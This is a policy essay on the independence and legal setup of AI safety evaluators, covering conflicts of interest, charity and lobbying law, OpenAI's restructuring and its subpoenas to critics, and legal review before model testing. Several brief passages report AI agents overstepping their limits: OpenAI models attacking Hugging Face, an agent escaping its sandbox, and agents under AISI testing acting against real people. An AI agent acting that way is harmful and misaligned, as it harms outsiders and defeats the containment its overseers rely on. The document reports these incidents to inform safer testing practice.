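Apollo's recusal rule is looser than the ban on equity that Anthropic wants for its evaluators, since a shareholder can stay on Apollo's staff and assess other companies. Selling the shares is the better remedy, because someone who owns shares in one developer may gain from a harsh report on its rival. But employees of a newly listed company often have to wait about six months before selling, and shareholders in a private company may have to wait until it arranges a sale.

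*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, as too lenient about conflicts of interest involving rivals. It contrasts AEF-1 with the rules two American heart associations set for the panels that write their guidelines. Under those rules, a panel member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

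Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim to know whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even so, OpenAI would have reason to worry about an assessor that its main competitor partly owns, and so would any reader of a critical report.

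A separate debate concerns the developers' own safety staff, who often receive much of their pay in shares. This matters to outside evaluators because they rely on these employees to answer questions candidly.

Opponents of equity argue that the people who decide whether a model is safe to release shouldn't profit from its release. They can cite the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, in which employees with shares to sell helped to overturn a decision by a board that was supposed to put safety first. A company can also use shares to deter former employees from criticising it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. He refused, although the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the demand after the press reported it.

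The main argument for letting safety researchers hold equity is that it helps recruit them. If safety researchers alone gave up shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and this would draw some excellent researchers who care about both safety and money away from safety work. Equity can also make researchers more independent in the long run, because those who have sold enough shares can afford to resign in protest.

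Shareholders have good reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company, but they can lose no more than the value of their shares, while the harm to the public could be far greater. Equity therefore gives staff too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

A developer could avoid much of the recruitment problem by paying safety staff the same amount in cash or in a broad index fund. A start-up may not have enough cash, but a large listed company could probably afford this for the few people who approve its risk assessments. A ban for everyone who works on safety would cost more and do less good, because most of them have no say over releases.

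### Spouses, and the case of Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In March 2017 it announced a three-year, $30m grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy's page about the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. They married later that year.

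Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where she became president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In his writing about AI, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through her. He took leave from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work directly on AI safety, later moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and joined Anthropic's staff in early 2025.

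The 2017 disclosure was unusually frank in describing living arrangements, which few grantmakers would publish. But readers could not learn from it whether someone without those ties would have made the grant. It would have been awkward for Karnofsky to recuse himself, because the grant was partly meant to give him a seat on OpenAI's board.

The conflict broadened after 2021, when Karnofsky was helping to run the field's largest funder while his wife was president and part-owner of Anthropic. He could have stayed out of decisions directly about Anthropic, but almost every grant in AI safety supports people who might criticise the company, advise it or work for it. Open Philanthropy was also linked to Anthropic through Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

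No public evidence shows that the marriage changed any grant. A grantmaker in this position could still hand its whole AI programme to someone without such a tie. If nobody suitable were available, it could ask an outsider to review a sample of the proposals it rejected, since bias is hardest to notice in projects that were never funded.

Evaluators can take a simpler approach and treat a partner's shares and job as their own. An evaluator whose partner works for the developer would then stay out of the assessment. The declaration form should also ask about parents and siblings. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then assesses the company, and objects that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal this.

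### Friends and housemates

Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The social ties that METR has acknowledged don't mean that any of its staff would have a conflict by that standard.

Friendship is too common in the field to justify recusal every time. A rule that excluded anyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave an evaluator with nobody to send there. Being housemates or former partners is easier to define than friendship, so an evaluator can recuse staff who have such ties to anyone whose work they would judge. For ordinary friendships, it can choose a lead assessor with no close friends at the developer and report how many team members have close friends there. It can also move the team out of any office shared with the developer's staff until the report is finished.

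### Former employers and job offers

According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 asks whether anyone on the evaluation staff works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who resigned last month can therefore answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of the gap. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show his recent job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive AI can be and contributed to the company's published account of GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report that tested GPT-4o for another evaluator, Transluce. Readers should have been able to find these ties in the reports' disclosures, though neither example shows that anyone softened a finding, and experience inside OpenAI may well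 have improved both reports.

Former employees should never judge work they did or supervised. For other work, an evaluator could adopt the heart associations' rule and let a former employee explain how the developer trains its models but not vote on the conclusions.

A pending job offer is a more serious problem, because the evaluator still has something to gain from pleasing the company. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist still accurately recorded that nobody on the team worked for Anthropic at the same time. METR evidently didn't hide the talks, but disclosing them was a weak remedy, because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence and readers had to rely heavily on the evaluators' judgment.

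US federal employees must generally stay out of matters that affect a company once they start negotiating with it for a job. An evaluator can adopt the same rule, but staff will hide their job talks if reporting them leads to a lost bonus or an awkward conversation with the whole team. They should be able to tell only the person who keeps the register, and then move to another project without having to explain why.

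### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a fixed wait before someone may move between a developer and a body that assesses it. Gyges quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. US law makes many senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a job at a bank they examined.

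The case for a similar rule in AI is that recusal starts too late. An evaluator may start considering a job with a developer months before anybody discusses one, and would have nothing to declare during that time. A year's wait makes the job more distant and less certain. It also reassures readers, who can check employment dates much more easily than motives.

The argument against waiting periods is that very few people can do this work. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. If five of them had left Anthropic within the past year, a strict rule would bar a fifth of the technical staff from any assessment of Anthropic, including those who best understood how the company trains its models. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a developer could also discourage people who might want to work for one later from becoming evaluators.

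The law also limits how an evaluator can stop its staff from moving to a developer. California, where many AI safety organisations work, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job. An agreement by the developer not to hire the evaluator's staff could break competition law. The evaluator can instead pay staff to wait before they move. Three more months on a $300,000 salary would cost $75,000 plus benefits, though the person could still resign and leave at once.

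Different rules for arrivals and departures would avoid most of these drawbacks. People who join from a developer could wait a year before they help make decisions about that company, but answer the team's questions in the meantime. Only those who lead an assessment would have to take a paid break before leaving to join the developer. If anyone else on the team joins the developer within six months of a report, a colleague with no ties to the company would check that person's judgments, and the evaluator would publish a correction if any looked too lenient.

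## Choosing where to incorporate and work

The choice of country or state determines which officials supervise an organisation, whether its donors get tax relief, how much it may lobby and what it must register if it works for someone abroad. It also affects who can demand its files in a lawsuit, and how close its staff are to the developers they study and the governments they advise.

### Where it incorporates, where it works and who pays

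An organisation's place of incorporation determines the rules on directors' duties, mergers and closing down. Many American organisations with no office in Delaware incorporate there because lawyers and investors know its corporate law well.

An organisation is subject to employment law and local taxes where it works, and often to a second supervisor. California's attorney general supervises charities from elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. An evaluator incorporated in Delaware with an office in Berkeley would therefore answer to the attorneys general of both states.

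Where donors live matters because countries usually limit tax relief to gifts to domestic charities. Americans generally can't deduct a gift made directly to a foreign charity. A US private foundation can give abroad, but it must either establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity or monitor how the recipient spends the grant. About 40 US states also require charities to register before asking residents for donations. So a London evaluator with Californian donors may need American lawyers even if it has no American staff.

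An AI safety organisation has to work near the people whose cooperation it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and an embedded evaluator must work wherever the developer will show it internal systems. London is better for working with the UK's AI Security Institute, Brussels for the European AI Office and Geneva for the United Nations. An evaluator could limit social ties with a developer's staff by sending only its assessment team to San Francisco and basing the colleagues who review the team's conclusions elsewhere.

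### Five jurisdictions compared

The table gives the main rules for charities in five places and lists an organisation that works in each. These organisations don't necessarily have charitable tax status.

| | Main supervisor | Tax relief for individual donors | Lobbying by charities | Register of foreign influence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and state attorneys general | Deduction from taxable income | Limited, with an optional spending formula | Yes, since 1938 | METR |
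| England and Wales | Charity Commission | Charity reclaims 25p for each £1 given | No spending cap, but it can't be the charity's purpose | Yes, since July 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Canada | Canada Revenue Agency | Federal credit of 29% or more on gifts above C$200, plus provincial credit | No spending cap if it serves the charity's purpose | Parliament passed a law in 2024 | LawZero |
| France | Tax authority and prefects | Income tax falls by 66% of the gift, within limits | No spending cap, but regular lobbyists must register | Yes, since October 2025 | SaferAI |
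| Switzerland | Public supervisors for foundations, none for most associations | Federal deduction of up to 20% of net income | No spending cap, but it can't be the main aim | No general register | Simon Institute |

The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI affects society and is part of the Nuffield Foundation, a registered charity. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to design safer AI systems. The Simon Institute in Geneva advises diplomats on governing AI.

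France has the most generous relief for ordinary gifts. A donor there who gives €1,000 pays €660 less income tax, while an American in the highest bracket saves at most $350 in federal tax on a gift of $1,000. But Americans who give away shares also avoid tax on the shares' rise in value, which for an early Anthropic employee can be worth almost as much as the deduction. Much of the new AI wealth is in such shares, so an organisation that wants donations from it has a strong reason to have a US charity that can receive them.

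Regulatory supervision can protect an organisation's mission or threaten it. The Charity Commission can freeze a charity's bank account, suspend its trustees and appoint a manager. After FTX collapsed, the Commission opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures, a British charity that had housed several effective altruism projects and received money from FTX's philanthropy. The inquiry took about two years and ended without a finding of wrongdoing by the trustees.

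In 2012 Canadian charities could spend only about a tenth of their resources on political activity. That year the government gave the Canada Revenue Agency extra money to audit that activity, and environmental groups that opposed new pipelines complained that they were the targets. In 2018 a court struck down the restriction, and Parliament rewrote the law. An AI safety organisation could face similar audits if it opposed a government's plans for data centres.

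Almost no official could do this to a Swiss association. Almost none would step in if its founders abandoned its mission either, so it needs stronger internal rules about who can change its purpose.

### Limits on lobbying

A US charity can't make lobbying a "substantial part" of its work. The phrase is vague, so most public charities that lobby would do better to choose the alternative Congress created in 1976, which sets spending limits. Each year, a charity that chooses it may spend an amount on lobbying equal to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1m.

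An evaluator that spends $8m a year could therefore spend $550,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, or $137,500, could go on urging the public to contact legislators. Lobbying here means supporting or opposing particular legislation. It doesn't include publishing the results of a model test, answering a legislative committee's written request for advice, or publishing a fair analysis of a bill that reaches a conclusion but doesn't tell readers to contact their representatives. Few evaluators will come close to the limit, but an advocacy group could reach it in one hard-fought campaign.

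English charities have more freedom to campaign for changes in the law. The Charity Commission lets them do so if it furthers their charitable purpose and doesn't become their only activity. Canadian charities have had similar freedom since the 2018 change. None of the five jurisdictions lets charities campaign for a political party.

### Registering foreign influence

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone who does political work in the United States at the order, request or direction of a "foreign principal" to register with the Department of Justice. Foreign principals include private people and organisations abroad as well as governments. The register is public, and someone who deliberately fails to register can go to prison.

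A foreign grant doesn't by itself make a US charity a foreign agent under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. METR takes money from the UK's AI Security Institute, but research that METR designs and publishes on its own initiative is not done at the British government's request. A US grantee that agreed to lobby Congress for a bill at the institute's request would probably have to register. The act exempts academic and scientific work unless it includes political activity for the foreign principal. Someone lobbying for a private foreign donor can often register under the ordinary lobbying law instead.

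The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is narrower about who counts as foreign. Its main tier covers efforts to influence British politics at the direction of a foreign power, a term that includes foreign governments but not private foundations or companies. Whoever makes such an arrangement has 28 days to register it. A stricter tier, which began with Russia and Iran, covers almost any activity in the UK that those governments direct.

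Suppose a donor in Estonia asks one group in Washington and another in London to lobby for limits on AI training. The Washington group would need to register under one of the two American laws or find another exemption. The London group would not have to register under the foreign-influence scheme, because the donor is not a government. But the London group would have to register if a US government agency directed it to lobby British ministers, even though the US and the UK are allies.

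An organisation can avoid most of these problems by refusing to let any foreign funder direct its policy work and stating this in the grant agreement. The clause must also be true in practice, because a funder's emails about which minister to see would be better evidence than the contract of who directs the work.

### The US public support test

A US charity whose money comes mostly from one foundation can lose its status as a public charity. To keep it, a charity must normally get at least a third of its support over five years from governments, the general public and other public charities, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025). Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support.

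Suppose a charity receives $10m over five years, with $9m from one private foundation and $1m from 50 donors who give $20,000 each. The IRS counts the foundation's money as public support only up to 2% of the total, which is $200,000.

| Source | Amount received | Amount that counts as public |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $9.0m | $0.2m |
| 50 donors of $20,000 each | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Total | $10.0m | $1.2m, or 12% |

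The charity fails the one-third test, but a charity with at least 10 per cent public support can still qualify if the facts and circumstances show that it depends on the public. The IRS looks at whether the charity continuously seeks money from a wide range of sources, whether its board represents broad public interests and whether the public benefits directly from its services. An evaluator that publishes its reports free of charge, appeals to many donors and has outsiders on its board would have a reasonable case.

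But the charity would have little room for error. If the foundation gave another $2.5m in the same period and nobody else gave more, public support would fall to exactly 10 per cent, the minimum, and any further money from the foundation would take it below that. To pass the one-third test while keeping the original $9m, the charity would need about $3.1m more from donors who each stay under the 2 per cent limit.

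A charity that fails both tests usually becomes a private foundation, unless it passed the year before. It then faces stricter rules, pays tax on its investment income and effectively loses the right to lobby. Donors can deduct cash gifts of up to 30 per cent of their income, instead of 60 per cent, and other private foundations have to supervise their grants to it more closely. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* warns that the status can put off donors and is often more expensive to maintain.

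If an evaluator became a private foundation, readers could learn who its large donors are, because private foundations have to publish those names and public charities don't. But a large funder usually prefers to reduce its grant rather than cause a grantee to become a private foundation. So the public support test can limit an evaluator's dependence on one foundation, or just leave it with less money.

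Several exceptions soften the rule:

- New charities have five years before they must pass. FAR.AI incorporated in October 2022, so if its tax year follows the calendar year, the test will first apply to it in 2027. The IRS advises charities to calculate their percentage privately before then.
- Grants from governments and most public charities count in full. An old IRS training text says that support from foreign governments can count too. But payment for work that mainly serves a government's own needs counts as a fee rather than a grant.
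- A charity can leave out an "unusual grant", meaning a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor who was attracted by the charity's public support. If the $9m qualified, the 50 other donors would supply all of the remaining support, and each would be exactly at the 2 per cent limit. A foundation that had helped to start the charity or gave to it every year would be unlikely to qualify.

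The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes a second version of the test, which also counts fees for charitable work. Three rich developers would still contribute very little public support to an evaluator, because fees from any one client count only up to $5,000 or 1 per cent of the year's support, whichever is larger. Gifts from the charity's largest donors don't count at all, which would reduce public support for the charity in the example from 12 per cent to 10 per cent.

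The public support test measures how broadly an organisation is funded, not how independent it is. If all 50 small donors worked for Anthropic, their gifts would still count in full. The whole $9m could also count if it came through a public charity that pooled other people's gifts, even if most of the pool came from one billionaire. The IRS would apply the 2 per cent limit if that billionaire had earmarked the money for the evaluator, but outsiders rarely see such instructions. An evaluator that cites its public charity status as evidence of independence therefore overstates what the status shows.

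### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring is a recent example of what state charity regulators can do. OpenAI incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

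Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The two officials let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on these conditions among others:

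- The nonprofit can remove the company's directors as well as appoint them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. Its chair can't sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in control of the company, a change to its mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

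Where an organisation works can matter even if it is incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but it can't move its headquarters out of California without first telling California's attorney general. He can also hire experts to review the move and charge OpenAI's nonprofit for them.

Critics doubt that the conditions have changed much. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, says that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors stay off the company's board. The second, Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline for appointing another such director. His appointment technically met the agreement's terms, but the other nine directors, who sit on both boards, still have to supervise themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a campaign against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and considers the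 most important to be the directors' duty to put the mission first on safety. Outsiders can't see what the directors considered, so they will find it hard to tell whether the directors are obeying that duty.

The agreement didn't protect OpenAI from other legal action. In September 2026 Bonta subpoenaed the company about its models' attack on Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the nonprofit and the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on charity law. No court has yet decided whether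 the allegations are true.

For an AI safety charity, an active attorney general gives some protection against a takeover. If a developer tried to buy an evaluator's research cheaply, or the evaluator's directors tried to turn it into a company they owned, the state could object when nobody else had the right to sue. But attorneys general in most states, including California, are elected politicians, and a charity can't choose a friendly one. US law does set some limits on them, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring every charity to hand over a list of its major donors. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) reports a more recent victory for nonprofits over a state's demands.

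### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Private companies can also demand a nonprofit's files. In US lawsuits, each side's lawyers can subpoena documents from people who aren't part of the case, usually without asking a judge first. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* cites an NBC News count of at least seven.

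One was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI asked for his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin kept quiet about this until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want the dispute to distract from it. He then accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

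OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston, who received the subpoena in Oklahoma. It requested all the group's sources of funding and every document about OpenAI's governance or investors. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said he would have been happy to answer a simple question about whether Musk funded him.

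OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. He also said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, disagreed in public. "This doesn't seem great," he wrote, adding that he might be risking his career.

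The subpoenas and their breadth are well documented, because Kwon himself published the requests, but the intention to intimidate is an allegation. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask whether Musk funded Encode, but that doesn't explain why it needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary highly critical of the company, similarly distinguishes sending subpoenas, which it accepts as routine, from demanding this much from a group because it had filed a brief.

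Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk didn't fund it, and had heard nothing more by October 2025. Musk lost the underlying case in May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims.

The subpoenas could do harm even if nobody complied. Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after the news coverage. A small organisation that criticises developers should buy insurance before it needs it and find a lawyer who will respond to a subpoena at short notice. It should also set a rule for how long to keep messages from sources and start following it before any dispute, because deleting relevant files once it expects a lawsuit can be illegal.

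Moving to another state wouldn't have put an organisation out of reach of a subpoena in the Musk case, because the case was in a federal court in California and lawyers in federal cases can serve subpoenas anywhere in the country. A group abroad would be harder to reach. The company would usually have to ask a foreign court for help, and English courts, for example, reject broad requests for every document on a subject. This protection is weaker for an organisation with American ties, because a US court can order an American citizen living abroad to produce documents and a US organisation to hand over files it controls in another country.

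### Does a second entity abroad add independence?

Some organisations set up a second legal entity in another country. Employing staff there and giving local donors tax relief are good practical reasons to do so. Independence is a weaker reason, because the two entities usually share leaders, funders and model access.

Shared directors are the most obvious problem. If the same people control both boards, a funder or developer that can persuade one board can persuade the other. OpenAI's nonprofit and company are legally separate, but nine directors sit on both boards. If an evaluator's American and British entities are just as closely tied, readers should treat them as one organisation.

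Funding can also link sister organisations in different countries. A US charity may collect donations for a sister organisation abroad, but its board must decide for itself how to use the money and be free to refuse a grant. Otherwise, its donors may lose their tax deductions. If the foreign organisation has no other income, the US board can therefore stop its work by refusing to fund it.

Basing an organisation abroad also doesn't change who owns the models. Adan and colleagues examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them, were never more than partly independent. Their study also covers richer institutions, and gives the European AI Office as an example of a body that, in the international joint tests, ran tests designed by others. A Swiss evaluator that reaches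 a Californian developer's model through the developer's own service also lacks full independence, because the developer can cut off its access.

A second entity is useful if it could keep operating for a year after the first closed. It would need its own donors or reserves, a majority of directors who don't sit on the other board, and staff who could run tests without the first entity's help. It would also need its own contracts with developers, because a nondisclosure agreement that binds the first entity's affiliates would stop the second from publishing what the first may not. Few evaluators have the resources for all of this, but it may suit a large one that fears its home government might turn against it.

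Running a second legal entity takes up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. Suppose a second board, set of accounts, payroll and legal adviser cost $100,000 a year. That is 1.25 per cent of an $8m budget but 12.5 per cent of an $800,000 one. A small organisation should usually have one entity, in the country where most of its staff work, and use an existing charity to collect tax-deductible gifts in other countries. If it has $100,000 to spend on independence, a larger reserve or a lawyer on call would probably help it more than a second entity.

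## Legal review before testing and publication

In a legal review, counsel checks a study, test, contract or publication under the law of each place concerned before it goes ahead. An evaluator based in one country can easily break the law of another. A researcher in London who tests a Californian company's model on a server in Ireland has at least three legal systems to consider. The law rarely requires a review, but it forbids some things that evaluators might do in their ordinary work, such as sending a model's answers about a pathogen to a colleague abroad.

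### How a review works

Most AI safety research doesn't need a lawyer. To catch the projects that do, whoever proposes one can fill in a short form before the organisation commits any money. A "yes" to any of these questions would send the project to counsel:

- Could the test reach a computer, account or person outside the organisation, or break a service's terms of use?
- Does it involve biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or anything classified?
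- Could the model produce material that is illegal to make or keep?
- Will the team collect or see personal data?
- Does a confidentiality agreement cover any of the work?
- Will the report criticise a named company or person?
- Could the findings move a share price?

Counsel then works out which jurisdictions' laws apply. This depends on where the staff, the servers, the developer and any third parties the test might harm are located. Citizenship can matter too, because some US export rules depend on it. A team split between two countries needs a lawyer qualified in each.

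Counsel advises on a project, but the organisation decides whether to go ahead. The head of research can approve most projects once counsel has replied. The board should decide if counsel sees a realistic chance of prosecution or of serious harm to outsiders. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note on an incident at OpenAI, recommends deciding in advance who may authorise weaker safeguards and how the team will test containment.

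Written legal advice is most useful if it separates what the law requires, what a contract requires and what counsel merely thinks prudent. The organisation must obey the law, but it can try to renegotiate a contract and can reject advice that is only prudent. Without these distinctions, researchers may treat every warning as a ban.

The organisation should record the test plan, the safeguards it relied on, who approved the test and why. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies to document each decision about safeguards before they make it, because a written risk analysis can help to rebut a charge of recklessness. The same analysis can also hurt the organisation if it shows that somebody foresaw the harm and went ahead. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests picking one use of an AI agent and checking whether the records alone show its instructions, its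 passwords, whom it contacted and who approved its actions. It also suggests asking which of those records would still exist after 90 days.

An organisation should repeat its legal review before publication and whenever the model, its tools, the countries involved or the law changes. In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access but, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.

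### Computers, accounts and terms of service

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and lets victims sue. Testing a model through an ordinary paid account is unlikely to be a crime, even if it breaks the provider's terms. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in 2021. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The provider can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

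The department's policy may also not cover tests for bias or harmful advice, because these aren't security flaws in the usual sense. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needed to cover such research explicitly.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone commits an offence if they use a computer intending to access a program or data that they know they have no authority to access. Parliament passed the act without a defence for good-faith researchers. An EU directive requires member states to make serious cases of intentional unauthorised access a crime, but its preamble says that breaking terms of service shouldn't be enough on its own to make someone criminally liable.

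An evaluator that uses its own account mostly risks losing the account. The risk is much bigger if it gives an agent unrestricted internet access, because the agent may reach computers whose owners never agreed to a test. Written permission from the developer doesn't remove this risk, since the developer can consent only for its own systems.

In March 2024 a group of researchers proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" for outside testing. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts without a fair appeal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that many companies' policies discouraged outside testing. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour the same month, but only for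 research into security flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that helps organisations use outside researchers to find flaws in their systems, published a broader version (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive some of their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. This largely meets the 2024 demand for legal protection. The announcement includes no right to appeal against account suspensions, and the safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. HackerOne names Anthropic among its customers but doesn't say which customers have adopted the framework, so an evaluator has to check each company's policy.

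### Biological, chemical and nuclear subjects

Export controls cover goods and some technical knowledge, including specialised information about certain pathogens, chemicals and equipment. US law treats showing controlled information to a foreign citizen who isn't a permanent resident as exporting it to that person's country, even when this happens inside the United States. British and EU rules mainly cover information that leaves the UK or the EU, which can happen by email or through a shared folder. Both sets of rules are stricter when someone knows that the information may help to make weapons of mass destruction.

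The US, British and EU systems all exempt published information and some research. The US exempts fundamental research whose results the researchers are free to publish. Britain and the EU exempt basic scientific research that isn't mainly directed at a practical goal, so a safety test of a commercial model may not qualify there.

The US definition gives evaluators a legal reason to insist on editorial freedom. If an evaluator lets a developer block publication, it may lose the exemption and need a licence to share its work with foreign colleagues. A brief check for the developer's own confidential information usually does not put the exemption at risk.

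A model's answers are harder to classify than a published paper, because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. It is prudent to restrict access to the raw answers until a specialist has checked them. SecureBio says it consults lawyers about complying with laws such as export controls, and that it may change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use are inadequate.

British law also makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to terrorists. Academic research can be such an excuse, so a team should record its research purpose before it starts. AI tests that involve nuclear weapons are best left to governments, because US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document.

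### Test material that is illegal to create

An evaluator can't lawfully test whether an image model will produce sexual images of children by prompting it for them. US federal law has no general exemption for researchers who make or keep such images. EU countries also ban them, with exceptions that vary by country.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers permit suitable organisations to possess AI tools adapted to create these images, under a "technology testing defence" described in the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). Ministers had widened the planned defence to cover extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The Act became law on 29 April, but only some of it took effect that June, according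 to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

An evaluator cannot use the defence until ministers have made the detailed regulations and authorised that evaluator. Once the new offence takes effect, anyone who makes or possesses one of these AI tools could face up to five years in prison. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes directors and managers liable if they consented to the offence or knowingly ignored it. The Act includes a separate defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, but it would be reckless to plan a test around that defence, because the evaluator would have to prove in court that it covered the work.

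An evaluator without authorisation can still examine a developer's filters and its records of how it removed illegal images from the training data. The evaluator should leave tests that could produce new illegal images to an authorised body.

### Personal data, confidentiality and defamation

Test records can contain personal data even if nobody meant to collect any, because a model may repeat names from its training data or an agent may look someone up. Evaluators based in the UK or the EU must have a lawful basis for keeping these records and must protect them. If a breach puts people at risk, the evaluator normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. HSF Kramer points out that accidental breaches count, and that the 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when it finishes investigating.

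The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's main privacy law applies to for-profit businesses, so an American nonprofit has fewer privacy duties. But its British or European partner can't simply send it personal data. The EU and the US have an agreement that lets certified American organisations receive such data. Most nonprofits aren't eligible, so they usually need a contract with standard data protection clauses.

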